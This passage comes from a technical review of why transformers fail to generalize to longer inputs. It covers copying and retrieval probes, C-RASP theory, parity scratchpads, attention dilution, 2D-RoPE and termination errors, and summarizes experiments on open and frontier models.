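The theory predicts less well how pretrained models behave when prompted. Veitsman and colleagues tested Llama 3 (8 and 70 billion parameters) and Qwen2.5 (7 and 32 billion) on strings of 10 to 50 tokens. The models copied repeated tokens almost perfectly but did poorly at retrieving from the first occurrence, the reverse of what the theory predicts for longer inputs. Strings this short are well within the lengths seen in pretraining, so the copying result does not contradict the theory.

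At every length and with every prompt, the models also retrieved the token to the right of a query more accurately than the one to the left, and copied forwards more accurately than backwards. C-RASP predicts no such difference. Veitsman and colleagues suggest that the difference comes from pretraining, since predicting ordinary text gives a model more training in finding what came after a token than what came before it.

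Their ablation experiments support this explanation. What they call an anti-induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies the token before it. When they disabled the induction heads, the models could no longer copy unique tokens forwards, while backward copying was almost unaffected. Disabling the anti-induction heads had the opposite effect. Fine-tuning on backward copying strengthened the anti-induction heads and largely removed the difference between the directions.

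A pretrained model can fail a backward or leftward probe because it saw few similar examples in training, even if it could learn a solution that extends to longer inputs. Prompt wording adds further uncertainty, since it changed retrieval accuracy a great deal, though it hardly affected copying accuracy.

The predicted errors appeared in the longer copies of nonsense Latin described earlier, where almost all errors began at tokens with more than one successor. In one case the source had a full stop after "magnam", but the model wrote "velit", which had followed "magnam" earlier. Length alone does not explain the errors, because when Veitsman and colleagues used the same prompts with 500 passages from recent research papers, similar in length to the Latin paragraphs (about 500 tokens each), the models copied them all without a mistake.

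About 45% of the distinct tokens in a paragraph were ambiguous in this way. Their share of the running text was probably higher, since a token must occur at least twice to be ambiguous. Some errors would therefore have begun at ambiguous tokens by chance, but nearly all would have done so only if those tokens made up almost the whole text. The analysis covers only copies close to the right length, so we can infer little from it about copies that went badly wrong.

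### Obstacles to long chains of thought

The same two lookups, repeated-token copying and last-occurrence retrieval, also limit what a model can do with a scratchpad. In principle, a transformer with a long enough scratchpad can simulate any computer. Kraus, Sarrof and colleagues (2026) asked in *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* whether a transformer can learn to do this in a way that extends to longer inputs.

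They proved that, with a fixed set of tokens, a C-RASP program that writes a scratchpad can solve only problems in the class TC⁰. These are the problems that circuits with a fixed number of layers can solve when their gates can take majority votes. Theorists already knew that transformers without a scratchpad are limited to this class, so under these conditions even a very long scratchpad does not let a model solve problems outside it. The proof again relies on the fact that counts can carry only a small amount of information from the input to the output.

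To simulate a computer, a model has to find a particular memory cell and then the value most recently written there. Finding the cell by position has the same limit as copying repeated tokens, and finding its latest value is last-occurrence retrieval. Kraus and colleagues avoid both by changing what the model writes.

They first give each cell a unique label, a signpost token, so that the model can find the cell by content. Then they have the model record changes instead of values. Suppose a cell starts at 0 and the scratchpad records the changes 0→1, 1→0 and 0→1. Two changes lead to 1 and one leads away from it, so the cell must now hold 1. The model can work this out by counting, without knowing which change came last.

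With an unlimited supply of signposts, this format can simulate any computer, using a scratchpad whose length is proportional to the running time plus the length of the input. The guarantee again applies to an idealized learner, and it relies on an extension of C-RASP that can compare labels without a separate rule for each one. The need for an unlimited supply is consistent with the parity experiments by Ebrahimi and colleagues, in which ten repeating colours failed.

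Kraus and colleagues tested the formats on transformers with 25 million parameters and learned absolute position embeddings. In the parity version, the model writes a new state only when the parity changes. For `0 0 1 0 1 0 0` it writes `E O E`, for even, odd, even. Models trained on up to 30 bits did this reliably on up to 60 bits, while models that wrote a state for every bit failed.

In the new parity format, the model only has to alternate between `E` and `O` until it has written one more state than there are 1s in the input, so it does not need to find any particular bit. The format removes the lookup but also replaces XOR with alternation, so the result alone cannot show which change mattered.

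In a harder task, models tracked five objects through a series of swaps. Signposts on the swaps let models handle series 1.7 times as long as those in training, and combining them with recorded changes improved the results further. In a simpler version with only two kinds of object, models with signposts alone had trouble updating the objects' positions on longer series, and recording changes solved this. Signposts therefore seem to help models find the next swap, while recording changes seems to help them recover the current state. Signposts also helped models evaluate nested logical formulas.

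All these results come from the three best runs for each format, which Kraus and colleagues selected using examples up to twice the training length. Models with signposts were also given the swaps in shuffled order during most of their training, so the labels are not the only difference between the models compared on that task.

Similar changes helped pretrained models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Signposts in the worked examples generally improved accuracy on formulas and swaps, with larger gains on longer problems. In another test, the models read code that repeatedly changed variables' values, then had to give the final values without intermediate reasoning. Comments such as `# node_b: 1 -> 0` made them more accurate, but these comments also repeat each new value, which might help a model that does not count changes.

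### How the theory separates lookup from other steps

A defender of the position-lookup view can reply that C-RASP still separates lookup from computation. Applying XOR to two neighbouring tokens takes one line, so interleaved parity has a C-RASP program. The standard scratchpad applies the same XOR and differs only in that the model must fetch each bit from a distance that grows with the string, but it has no such program. The theory therefore places the difficulty in lookup, as Ebrahimi and colleagues do.

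This agreement comes partly from Huang and colleagues' assumptions. They allow a program to use only short, fixed distances, and their idealized learner avoids attention between distant tokens that depends on position alone. They argue that ordinary training has a similar tendency because of how models are initialized. If so, the limit that copying and running parity share is largely a limit on position lookup, and the third view explains the first more than it contradicts it.

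The success of position coupling at both copying and addition also supports this view, because coupling turns a growing distance into a fixed one, which is the kind C-RASP allows.

The theory predicts failure for several distinct reasons, some of which have little to do with finding tokens. For example, computing parity in a single token requires no position lookup, but no C-RASP program can do it, because C-RASP can count the 1s but cannot test whether the count is odd.

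| Task | C-RASP program? | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Unique-token copy, forward or backward | Yes | |
| Retrieval next to a unique query or a first occurrence | Yes | |
| Retrieval next to a last occurrence | No | Finding the latest of several matches |
| Repeated-token copy, forward or backward | No | Fetching distant tokens that content does not identify |
| Addition | No | Fetching the matching digits |
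| Parity with a standard scratchpad | No | Fetching the current bit |
| Interleaved parity | Yes | |
| Parity with a scratchpad that records only changes | Yes | |
| Parity in a single token | No | Testing whether a count is odd |

According to this classification, a model should pass a unique-token copying probe at lengths where it fails at addition or running parity. Passing would be weak evidence of whether the model can find the digits or bits those tasks need. The model should eventually fail to copy binary strings, as it does at running parity, so failing at both would not by itself show that one failure causes the other.

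The theory does not predict the length at which each failure begins, and Zhou and colleagues acknowledge the same about RASP-L. Two tasks without a program can fail at quite different lengths in the same model, and only an experiment at matched lengths can show whether they do.

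## The view that longer inputs harm the task even when retrieval succeeds

On the fourth view, it is too early to blame the parity computation when a model copies 40 bits correctly but gets their parity wrong. The length of the input may have disrupted a computation that works on short inputs, or the lookup may work when the model is only copying but fail when it is also computing.

The evidence comes mainly from pretrained language models reading thousands of tokens of prose, data or blank space. Most of the parity and addition tests described so far used a few hundred tokens at most.

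### Correct recitation, wrong answers

In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) lengthened short problems with irrelevant filler. They split each problem into a question and the evidence needed to answer it, and put the filler between the two. The tasks were school maths problems, multiple-choice exam questions, Python programming, and a synthetic task in which the model reads the values of 50 variables and adds up three of them.

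To check retrieval, they asked two open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, to recite the evidence and the question word for word in a separate run, and counted any difference as a failure. With 30,000 tokens of essays as filler, Llama recited 97% of the exam questions perfectly, the same as without filler, but its accuracy in answering them fell from 63% to 39%. Mistral recited 99% of the variable lists perfectly, while its accuracy on the sums fell from 68% to 2%. But Mistral's score for reciting the exam questions fell by 29 points, more than its accuracy in answering them did.

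Recitation is itself a copying probe, but a model can pass it by matching what it has just written. The sums require looking up variables by name, whereas a model can recite 50 variables in order without doing so. Perfect recitation therefore doesn't rule out failed retrieval on the sums. The exam questions are better evidence because the model needs the whole problem description and doesn't have to pick one item from a list. Even for those questions, a separate recitation run cannot show what the model read while answering.

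Du and colleagues then tried to remove the distraction. In one version, they replaced the essays with spaces. In another, they put the spaces before the evidence, so that the question followed it directly. In a third, they masked the filler between the evidence and the question, so that the model could attend only to those two. The table gives the smallest and largest losses across the four tasks, in percentage points, with 30,000 tokens of filler.

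| Filler | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Essays between evidence and question | 12 to 85 | 20 to 66 |
| Spaces between evidence and question | 7 to 48 | 11 to 30 |
| Spaces before the evidence | 7 to 20 | 8 to 17 |
| Masked tokens between evidence and question | 20 to 50 | 8 to 34 |

With masking, the same tokens compete for attention as in the short version, and only the distance between evidence and question grows. Both models use RoPE, so distance affects their attention scores, and Du and colleagues link the loss to a positional bias from training. With the spaces in front, the distance stays the same, but the spaces still take some of the attention. Each arrangement therefore removes one way length can interfere with retrieval but leaves the other. A model can evidently recite a problem and fail to solve it, but the cause could still be that it retrieves the problem poorly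 while solving it.

Larger commercial models lost less. With 30,000 spaces between evidence and question, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 lost at most 7 points on any task, and neither made a mistake on the sums, but Claude's accuracy on the exam questions fell from 82% to about 15%. That is below the 25% expected from guessing, so Claude probably often failed to answer in the expected form. Du and colleagues did not measure recitation for these models, which sometimes refused to recite long inputs.

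As a remedy, they had the model recite the evidence and then solve the problem in a new prompt containing only the recitation and the question. With about 26,000 tokens of essays, this raised Mistral's accuracy on the maths problems from 36% to 67%. The method also helped a little with no filler (71% to 76%), so a shorter input does not explain the whole gain. Still, Mistral could often find the evidence in a long input and solve the problem in a short one, yet fail when it had to do both at once.

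Newer models show a similar effect. In *Reasoning Shift*, Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev (2026) put passages of Shakespeare before olympiad-style maths problems. Accuracy fell from 74.5% to 67.8% for Qwen3.5-27B, from 73.8% to 64.0% for gpt-oss-120b, and from 82.8% to 80.3% for Gemini 3 Flash Preview. The models also reasoned more briefly, with Qwen3.5 writing 43% fewer tokens.

In a further test, they removed the last 64 tokens from nearly finished reasoning by Qwen3-32B and had the model write 64 new ones. The model ended its reasoning within those 64 tokens 46% of the time when the prompt included 16,000 tokens of irrelevant text, compared with 21% when it contained only the problem. Both cases started from the same reasoning, so the irrelevant text must have changed how the model continued. This is the clearest evidence that length alters the procedure. But the test concerns how long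 a model keeps checking its work, which has no counterpart in a parity scratchpad with one output per bit.

### A lookup that fails after a calculation

In *RecaLLM*, Whitecross and Rahimi (2026) tested the same kind of lookup with and without a calculation before it. The prompt contained a long list of numbered keys, each with a random string as its value. In one version, the model was given a key and had to return its value. In the other, it first had to solve a maths problem whose answer was the key.

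The models stayed highly accurate on the maths at every length, but they were much worse at finding the value afterwards. The table gives the percentage of correct values, averaged over contexts of 4,000 to 32,000 tokens. The last column is from a follow-up test described below.

| Model | Key given | Key from maths problem | Key and start of entry supplied after the maths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 80.6 | 27.1 | 40.7 |
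| ProLong 8B | 79.5 | 7.7 | 22.2 |
| R1-Distill-Llama 8B | 61.1 | 32.0 | 32.8 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 67.1 | 33.0 | 37.7 |
| Qwen3 8B, thinking off | 82.2 | 47.6 | 53.2 |
| Qwen3 8B, thinking on | 72.9 | 53.4 | 52.5 |

The extra length of the reasoning cannot explain the drop. With thinking off, Qwen3 wrote on average only 236 more tokens than it did for the direct question, in contexts of thousands of tokens. ProLong and R1-Distill did worse partly because they often didn't attempt the lookup. After solving the maths correctly, ProLong attempted it only 66% of the time and R1-Distill only 41%, while the other models almost always did.

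The follow-up tested whether the models had lost track of the key. Whitecross and Rahimi took cases where the model had done the maths correctly and stopped it just before it looked up the value. They restated the key and inserted the start of the matching entry exactly as it appeared in the list. The model only had to copy the rest, but it still failed about half the time or more. In one example, the inserted text ended with `2880,` and Qwen3 continued with the same wrong value it had produced without help.

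An induction head should be able to find the earlier `2880,` and copy what follows. Whitecross and Rahimi suspect that the reasoning interferes because it contains many related tokens. In the example, the model had already written 2880 several times while solving the problem, and the right value followed none of them. A lookup by content therefore had more false matches than it would have had after a direct question.

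A stand-alone probe can therefore overstate how well the model can look things up during a task. In the probe, the prompt specifies what to fetch, so the model can answer at once. During a task, the model must first work out what to fetch, and by then it may have written text that resembles its target. Running parity could have the same problem, because its outputs are 0s and 1s like the input bits, so they add false matches without helping the model track its position. The experiment did not include parity, so this is a conjecture.

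At 64,000 tokens and above, the models did badly even when the prompt named the key. Llama, for example, found the value 25.5% of the time. The probe would have detected a problem at those lengths but underestimated its size, because accuracy after the maths was only 2.2%.

As a remedy, Whitecross and Rahimi trained models to mark the points where they need something from the context. Within a marked span, the model can write only text that appears word for word in the context. This raised Qwen2.5's accuracy after a maths problem from 23.0% to 97.6% in the shorter contexts. The training included problems of this kind, so the gain reflects practice as well as the restriction to copied text.

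### How much of the loss is retrieval?

Zhang, Srinivasa and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Reveals More Than Tokens*, argue that failed retrieval causes most of the loss on long inputs. In their Deduction benchmark, the model might read that Nancy is 92 and Quinn is 77 years younger, and then have to give Quinn's age. Facts about other people and up to 32,000 tokens of filler surround these two facts. Three small models that reasoned step by step scored 95% to 99% without filler, but 14%, 28% and 70% at 32,000 tokens.

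The models usually found the fact that mentioned Quinn but often missed Nancy's age, which the question did not mention. When the question asked for Nancy's age directly, retrieval improved by 35%. When the researchers repeated both facts after the long text, accuracy returned to 85% of its level without filler. They suggest the remaining loss is due to attention spreading over the long input, but did not test this.

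Repeating the facts at the end is much like placing the evidence next to the question, as Du and colleagues did. With 30,000 spaces in front, their two models kept between 68% and 92% of their short-input accuracy, depending on the task. Both studies found a loss that remained when the evidence was near the question, so they agree more than their conclusions suggest.

The results differ more in how much of the loss came from distant evidence. Distance accounted for most of the loss in Deduction, but in Du and colleagues' experiments its share depended on the task. Moving the evidence next to the question reduced Llama's loss on the sums from 48 points to 20, but its loss on the exam questions stayed at about 20. The sums, like Deduction, require the model to pick out particular items, so it makes sense that they benefited more.

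The Deduction result is good evidence against damaged computation as the main cause, at least when the arithmetic is this easy. It is also a second case in which the model misses a fact in the middle of a task but retrieves it when asked directly. The tests covered only models of 3 to 8 billion parameters, with 100 examples at each length.

Length also seems to be only one difficulty among several. *Beyond Context Length* (2026) used a statistical analysis of four language models to compare scores on questions at the 25th and 75th percentiles of several properties. Scores were 1.7 points lower with longer context, 1.6 points lower with deeper reasoning, and 2.1 points lower with more evidence.

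### Attention dilution

Attention dilution is the name for the effect described earlier, in which extra tokens take weight from the right one. Bansal, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Let's (not) just put things in Context*, calculated how far the right token's score must stand above the others. To guarantee it a weight of at least $1-\varepsilon$ in an input of $T$ tokens, its lead over every other token must be at least

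$$\log\frac{(T-1)(1-\varepsilon)}{\varepsilon}$$

To receive 90% of the attention weight, the target token's score needs a lead of 5.9 over the other tokens' scores in a 40-token input and 10.5 in a 4,000-token input. Training on short inputs does little to teach a model the larger lead. Generating more reasoning tokens doesn't solve the problem unless one of them puts substantial weight on the target, because each reads the input through the same attention mechanism. When Bansal and colleagues had models search for one error in code or in a transaction log, extra reasoning helped with short inputs but hardly at all with long ones.

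Dilution can occur even without unfamiliar positions. *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* (2024) demonstrates this with a model that has to identify a property of the largest item in a set, where order is irrelevant. The model was trained on sets of up to 16 items, and its attention became more even as the sets grew.

Gollapudi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?*, found the same in a language model trained to name the document that answers a query. They trained it on 256 documents at a time and restarted the position count at each document, so larger collections introduced no new positions. As the collection grew from 500 to 10,000 documents, accuracy fell from 95.8% to 0.2%, and the right document's share of the attention output in one important layer fell from 91% to 1%.

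Multiplying the attention scores by the logarithm of the number of documents, a method adapted from *Scalable-Softmax Is Superior for Attention* (2025), raised accuracy at 10,000 documents to about 17%. A conventional search model of the same size, which does not spread attention over the collection, reached only 20%, so much of the remaining difficulty probably comes from having many similar documents to choose from.

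How much an added token dilutes attention depends on what it is. In measurements from *The First Drop of Ink* (2026), a token from a misleading passage added about 340 times as much to the softmax denominator as one from an easily dismissed passage. This may partly explain why essays did more damage than spaces. Dilution can also be harmless. *Exposing Attention Glitches with Flip-Flop Language Modeling* (2023) points out that if few of the other tokens carry competing information, the normalization step after attention can restore the weakened signal's size, so the prediction need not change.

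Testing keyed retrieval at the same input length helps distinguish dilution from position failure, because the task does not require the value's position but every added token still competes for attention. If keyed retrieval works at a length where returning the k-th token fails, position failure is the more likely cause. If both fail, dilution is a possible cause. The test does not fully separate the two in models with RoPE, because distance also affects the scores of matching keys.

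In *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (2025), small models with ordinary softmax attention were 80.2% accurate on a keyed-recall task at 256 times the training length, but 0% accurate on reversing a string at only four times. With a sparse form of attention, which can give low-scoring tokens no weight, accuracy on the longer reversals was 96.4%. This further complicates the diagnosis of the softmax models' failure on reversal, which looks like a position failure.

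Dilution may therefore harm a position lookup long before it harms a keyed one. A matching key can score far above the rest, whereas neighbouring positions often score almost the same. A model whose attention is sharp enough to pass the keyed probe may still fail to separate the 40th position from the 41st. A useful second test would sharpen attention and change nothing else. *AdaRoPE* (2026) makes such a test easier to design because it adjusts the rotation of positions and the scaling of attention scores separately.

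### From long documents to short arithmetic

It is unclear how much of this applies to parity on 40 or 60 bits, though some dilution of attention could occur even at those lengths. If each wrong token gets 1% of the target's weight, as in the RoPE head described earlier, the target's share of attention falls from 84% at 20 tokens to 63% at 60. The target would still get most of the attention, but a model that works only when nearly all of it is on the target could start to make errors.

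The interleaved parity format is evidence that length alone does little harm at this scale, because it is about as long as the standard scratchpad and still worked at 60 bits.

The padding method of Du and colleagues would be a more direct check. A researcher could take a 10-bit parity problem that the model solves and add irrelevant tokens until the input is as long as the 40-bit problem it fails. The model would need some padded training examples, because an unfamiliar format could itself cause errors. If accuracy stayed high with more padding between the bits and the answer than in training, neither the extra tokens nor the extra distance would be enough to explain the failure at 40 bits.

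## Do models track position when the text repeats?

Repetition makes a string harder to copy for a model that matches recent text, but not for one that finds each token by its position. In `0 0 0 1 0 0 0 0`, for example, most short stretches occur more than once, so the recent text often matches several places. Results on repetitive strings are therefore direct evidence on the disagreement between the first two views.

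When a model fails to copy a text, it may have read the wrong source token, or it may have read every token correctly but stopped at the wrong time. Repetition makes both errors more likely, and exact match doesn't distinguish between them.

### Frontier models on repetitive strings

In June 2026, Wen and colleagues asked five leading models (GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen3.6-Plus) to copy strings made from two symbols. They chose symbols that each model's tokenizer keeps as single tokens, so for GPT-5.5 they sometimes used `000` and `111` instead of `0` and `1`. The strings had between 128 and about 4,100 symbols, well within the models' context windows.

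They generated repetitive strings in two ways. In imbalanced strings, one symbol is much more common than the other, and in this test it made up 95% of the string on average. Recursive-flip strings start from a single bit. At each round, the generator writes the string so far, a random bit, and the string so far again. Starting from `0`, two rounds might give `0 1 0` and then `0 1 0 0 0 1 0`. After copying the first `0 1 0`, the model has to continue, but the same three bits also end the string, so the bits alone don't show whether to continue or stop. (Longer strings are cut to the required length, which can change the ending.)

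Every model became less accurate as the strings got longer, and accuracy often fell well below 50%. Length and repetition both affected difficulty, so Wen and colleagues also ran a test that varied only repetition. They repeated a block of 4 to 10 symbols until the string had 1,000 symbols, then flipped each symbol with a fixed probability. With a block of 10, flipping 2% of the symbols leaves 82% of the blocks intact, while flipping 10% leaves 35%. GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3.6-Plus all copied less accurately when more blocks were intact.

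Flips would make no difference to a model that reads by position. A model that matches recent text would tend to write the usual continuation where the source has a rare flip, and it could also lose its place among the identical blocks. Since the length was the same throughout, the result is good evidence that these models use content when they copy.

In a second task, closer to ordinary use, the models had to turn a comma-separated list of 200 to 500 measurements into a Python list. The measurements came from nine simulated signals, such as a triangle wave or a pendulum, and each list exactly repeated one cycle of 2 to 10 numbers. The models again failed on many of the lists.

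These failures may come more from stopping at the wrong point than from copying the wrong numbers. When a list repeats exactly, a model that matches a whole cycle will find the right next number even if it matches the wrong repetition. But the numbers don't show when to stop. Exact-match scoring can't confirm this explanation.

A lack of training on the task doesn't fully explain the failures on binary strings. Wen and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, on 200,000 imbalanced strings of up to 1,000 symbols, and it still failed to copy reliably.

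Guo and colleagues asked models to copy strings of 30 to 3,000 letters, with 50 strings for each length and type. Some strings were random, some were made up of runs averaging about 100 identical letters, and some repeated a single letter. GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen3.5 copied the random strings almost perfectly but often failed on the repetitive ones, so length alone can't explain the failures.

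In most of these tests, the models used little or no reasoning, although Guo and colleagues also ran GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro with medium reasoning. The results may not hold for newer models or for models that can copy by running code.

### What small transformers learn from repetitive text

The tests of frontier models show that repetition causes errors, but they don't show what the models do instead of looking up a position. To study this, Wen and colleagues trained small transformers from scratch to copy binary strings of up to 100 bits.

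Models trained on random bits copied other random strings perfectly but did poorly on imbalanced strings. We would expect this if the models find their place by matching content. About 13 bits are usually enough to identify a place in 100 random bits, but if one symbol makes up 95% of the string, about half of all 13-bit stretches contain only that symbol and are therefore identical.

Models trained long enough on imbalanced strings could copy all three kinds of string almost perfectly at the training lengths. But models using RoPE, ALiBi, NoPE, or a mixture of RoPE and NoPE failed on longer strings.

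Random training text seems to have led models to rely on content, as the second view predicts. Repetitive text seems to have pushed models towards a lookup that could handle repetition, but only at familiar lengths, which fits the first view. Friedman and colleagues found a similar effect in their chatbot experiments, where moderate repetition in training favoured position.

#### One layer is too few, but two can be enough

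Wen and colleagues proved that no one-layer transformer with RoPE, ALiBi or NoPE can copy every binary string of up to five bits. In one layer, the query depends only on the last token, because no earlier layer has added information about the string's length. If that token is a 1, the query is the same whether the string has three bits or five, although the bit to copy is farther back in the longer string.

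A second layer gives the model a way to use that information. In the first layer, tokens can record where they stand relative to fixed markers, such as the words before the input and output. The second layer can then match the records. Wen and colleagues proved that a two-layer RoPE transformer can copy all binary strings up to a length of order

$$\frac{\rho^2}{\log\rho}$$

where $\rho$ limits the overall size of the model's parameters.

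This is consistent with the C-RASP result that no program can copy repeated tokens at every length, because any fixed limit on the parameters still gives a maximum length. The theorem also shows that parameters exist that copy by position, so when a two-layer RoPE model fails within that maximum, the failure must come from what it learned.

#### Both kinds of lookup in one model

Wen and colleagues examined strings that a small RoPE model copied incorrectly. The model had two heads in its first layer and one in its second, and its attention maps suggest that it learned a mixture of the two methods.

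In the first layer, many tokens attended to the markers around the input, as they would if the model were computing each token's position. The layer also had diagonal patterns, in which each token attended a fixed distance back. These patterns are typical of the first step of an induction head.

Even at a length within the training range, the head in the second layer attended to the correct source bits but also, at regular intervals, to incorrect ones nearby. On a string longer than any in training, attention to the markers became patchy after the copy passed the longest training length, and then broke down. Ebrahimi and colleagues saw their parity model lose track of the input at the same point.

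Wen and colleagues conclude that the model combines a position method tied to familiar lengths with a content method that repetition disrupts, which explains both kinds of failure. The maps are weaker evidence than the training experiments, because they come from a few examples and one small model, and a head can attend to a token without affecting the answer. Disabling each pattern in turn would show more clearly what it contributes. Applying this explanation to GPT-5.5 is conjecture.

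### 2D-RoPE makes the distance fixed

If position lookup is hard because the distance changes, an encoding that keeps the distance fixed should help with repeated text. Wen and colleagues designed such an encoding, 2D-RoPE, which gives each token a row number and a column number. A line break starts a new row and resets the column to zero. Half of each query and key rotates by the row number and the other half by the column number.

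Suppose the model is copying `1 1 0` and has written the first two bits.

| Column | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 0 | `Input` | `:` | `1` | `1` | `0` |
| Row 1 | `Output` | `:` | `1` | `1` | to be written |

The last token available to the model is in column 3 of row 1, and the model must retrieve the bit in column 4 of row 0, which is one row up and one column to the right. The same move works at every step and for a string of any length.

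After training on strings of up to 100 bits, one-layer models with 2D-RoPE copied strings 1,000 times as long without error. Twelve-layer models did so up to 100 times the training length. A standard induction head needs more than one layer, so the one-layer models were almost certainly using position. The deeper models may have done less well because they could fit the training data in other ways.

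Wen and colleagues also gave a theoretical reason to expect this. They constructed a one-layer 2D-RoPE model whose attention depends only on the tokens' rows and columns, not on what the tokens are. They proved, under some assumptions, that the parameters that best fit short strings also copy much longer ones. The proof doesn't show that ordinary training finds those parameters, but the experiments suggest it comes close.

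To test the idea in language models, they pretrained models on ordinary text and fine-tuned them on imbalanced strings of up to 1,000 bits. The table gives the percentage of strings that the 1.4-billion-parameter models copied exactly.

| Encoding | 1,000 bits | 2,000 bits | 4,000 bits | 8,000 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoPE | 99.6 | 26.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| RoPE and 2D-RoPE in alternate layers | 100.0 | 73.6 | 3.6 | 0.0 |
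| 2D-RoPE | 100.0 | 100.0 | 92.0 | 61.8 |

The RoPE model copied repetitive strings almost perfectly at the training lengths, but failed on nearly three-quarters of them at twice that length. Smaller models with 2D-RoPE also improved on RoPE, but copied at most 16% of the 8,000-bit strings. The three large models had similar average scores on common-sense questions, so better general language ability doesn't explain the advantage in copying.

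A further experiment shows that row alignment mattered. When Wen and colleagues replaced the line break between input and output with an asterisk, 2D-RoPE put everything in one row and lost nearly all its advantage on longer strings. Auto-2D-RoPE, which learns where to start a new row, still copied them. The strings and the task were the same, so this loss is hard to explain unless the models were using the columns.

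2D-RoPE may also improve lookup by content, in addition to repairing lookup by position. In the abstract of the conference version, Wen and colleagues report large gains on needle retrieval, which models usually solve by content.

An obvious next experiment to help tell a failed lookup from a failed algorithm is running parity. If the model writes the running parities on a new line, each bit it needs is one row up and one column to the right, as in copying. If 2D-RoPE restored copying but not parity at the same length, position lookup would probably not be the only obstacle. Wen and colleagues did not test parity.

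### Copying a run of one letter

Suppose a model has to copy 300 `b`s. It can read from the wrong position in the source and still write the right letter. But it has to stop after the 300th, and the recent text looks the same after 299 letters as after 300. Copying one repeated letter therefore tests almost only whether the model stops at the right point.

Random text makes stopping much easier. If a random string ends in `q f x`, a model can find `q f x` in the source, detect the end marker after it, and stop without tracking how many letters it has written.

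Guo and colleagues give three examples of Qwen3.5 failing to copy 300 identical letters. It wrote too many letters in one, too few in another, and none in the third. Over all lengths, the model gave empty answers for 69 of the 250 one-letter strings, 43 of the 250 strings made of long runs, and none of the random strings. An empty answer may mean that the model misinterpreted an unusual request, so it is weaker evidence of a counting problem than an answer with too many letters.

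Tokenization also changes the task, because the model may never process the letters individually. In one common tokenizer, 300 `b`s become 75 copies of the token `bbbb`, and a run of 301 would need at least one different token. The model has to reproduce the right number of tokens, including any shorter one at the end. The two-symbol strings used by Wen and colleagues avoid this problem but don't separately test whether the model stops at the right point.

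### Overfitting to familiar output lengths

Termination errors also occur without long runs. In *Sequence Length is a Domain*, Variš and Bojar (2021) trained encoder-decoder transformers to perform simple operations on binary strings of 11 to 15 characters. The table gives the percentage of entirely correct outputs.

| Task | 0–10 characters | 11–15 characters | 16–20 characters |
|---|---|---|---|
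| Copy | 62.6 | 100.0 | 0.0 |
| Remove the first character | 52.5 | 100.0 | 0.0 |
| Remove the last character | 0.1 | 100.0 | 0.0 |
| Reverse | 0.0 | 84.4 | 0.0 |

The model copied only 63% of the shorter strings. Untrained positions can't explain these failures, because every training string had characters in positions 1 to 10. The model had learned something that depended on the string's overall length.

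Translation experiments show more directly that output length was involved. Variš and Bojar trained separate English-to-Czech models on sentences of different lengths, and each model did best when the correct translation was about as long as those in its training data. A model trained on translations of 71 to 80 tokens wrote outputs up to ten times too long when the correct translation had 10 tokens or fewer.

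They then joined two or three short sentence pairs into examples with 51 to 60 output tokens. A model trained on these did about as well on long sentences as one trained on genuinely long sentences. The joined examples gave the model practice in writing long outputs but not in connecting words across a long sentence, so some of the original loss must have come from output length itself.

*Adversarial Testing as a Tool for Interpretability* (2024) examined what such models output before they stop. On strings longer than those in training, almost no output was entirely correct. But when the task was to copy the string, or to flip each symbol to the other one, the output was usually correct until it stopped too soon.

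Flipping adds a simple computation to copying, so this comparison is close to a matched probe. Both models failed at the same length and in the same way, and what they wrote contained no wrong reads or flips. This suggests that both had learned to stop at a familiar length. If we looked only at exact match, we might blame lookup for both failures.

A correct beginning doesn't prove that the lookup would have continued to work, because it comes from positions the model saw in training. The same is true of the correct but unfinished outputs of Dubois and colleagues' location attention. Reversal starts with the last input token, which is at an unfamiliar position, and its outputs were wrong from the beginning. That could be a reading failure, although comparing beginnings may be too strict a test for reversal.

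*Adversarial Testing as a Tool for Interpretability* suggests preventing the model from writing the end marker and checking what it writes next. If the next tokens were correct, the model's only fault would be stopping too early. If they were wrong, the early stop would have hidden a failed lookup.

Without such a check, a sudden drop in accuracy is hard to interpret. *How Many Different Outputs Can a Transformer Generate?* (2026) fine-tuned pretrained models to copy random strings of up to 50 tokens. Accuracy stayed near 100% on short strings, then dropped abruptly at a length that varied between models. The paper had predicted a drop based on a limit on how many different outputs a fixed transformer can produce. But the models weren't trained to copy more than 50 tokens, so the drop alone doesn't favour this explanation over a learned limit on length.

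### How a transformer can lose count in a long run

Overfitting explains errors at unfamiliar lengths, but some models miscount even at lengths they were trained on. Guo and colleagues proved that certain transformers must eventually miscount because computers round numbers.

Rounding can make a running total stop growing. If we keep only three significant digits and add 1 repeatedly, the total goes from 998 to 999 to 1,000. The next sum is 1,001, which rounds back to 1,000, so the total never changes again.

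The proof applies this to attention in a long run of one letter. It covers models whose only information about position is a penalty on attention scores that stops changing beyond some distance. NoPE qualifies because it has no penalty, and so does Hard-ALiBi with limited windows. The argument has four steps:

1. Before the first layer, every letter in the run has the same vector.
2. Attention adds up the contributions of earlier letters from left to right. Letters far enough back all get the same penalty, so each adds the same amount.
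3. Rounding eventually stops the totals from changing. Beyond that point, every letter in the run gets the same result from the first layer.
4. The next layer therefore starts with a long stretch of identical vectors, and the same thing happens again. After the last layer, one more letter in the run makes no difference to the prediction.

A model in this state can't finish a long copy correctly, and making it wider doesn't help. If it writes `b` as the last letter, it predicts `b` again one step later, when it should stop, and keeps writing `b` until it runs out of context.

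With $p$-bit numbers, the total can take at most $2^p$ different values, so it must stop changing within $2^p$ additions. For a NoPE model with $D$ layers, the prediction becomes constant after a run of at most

$$D\cdot 2^p$$

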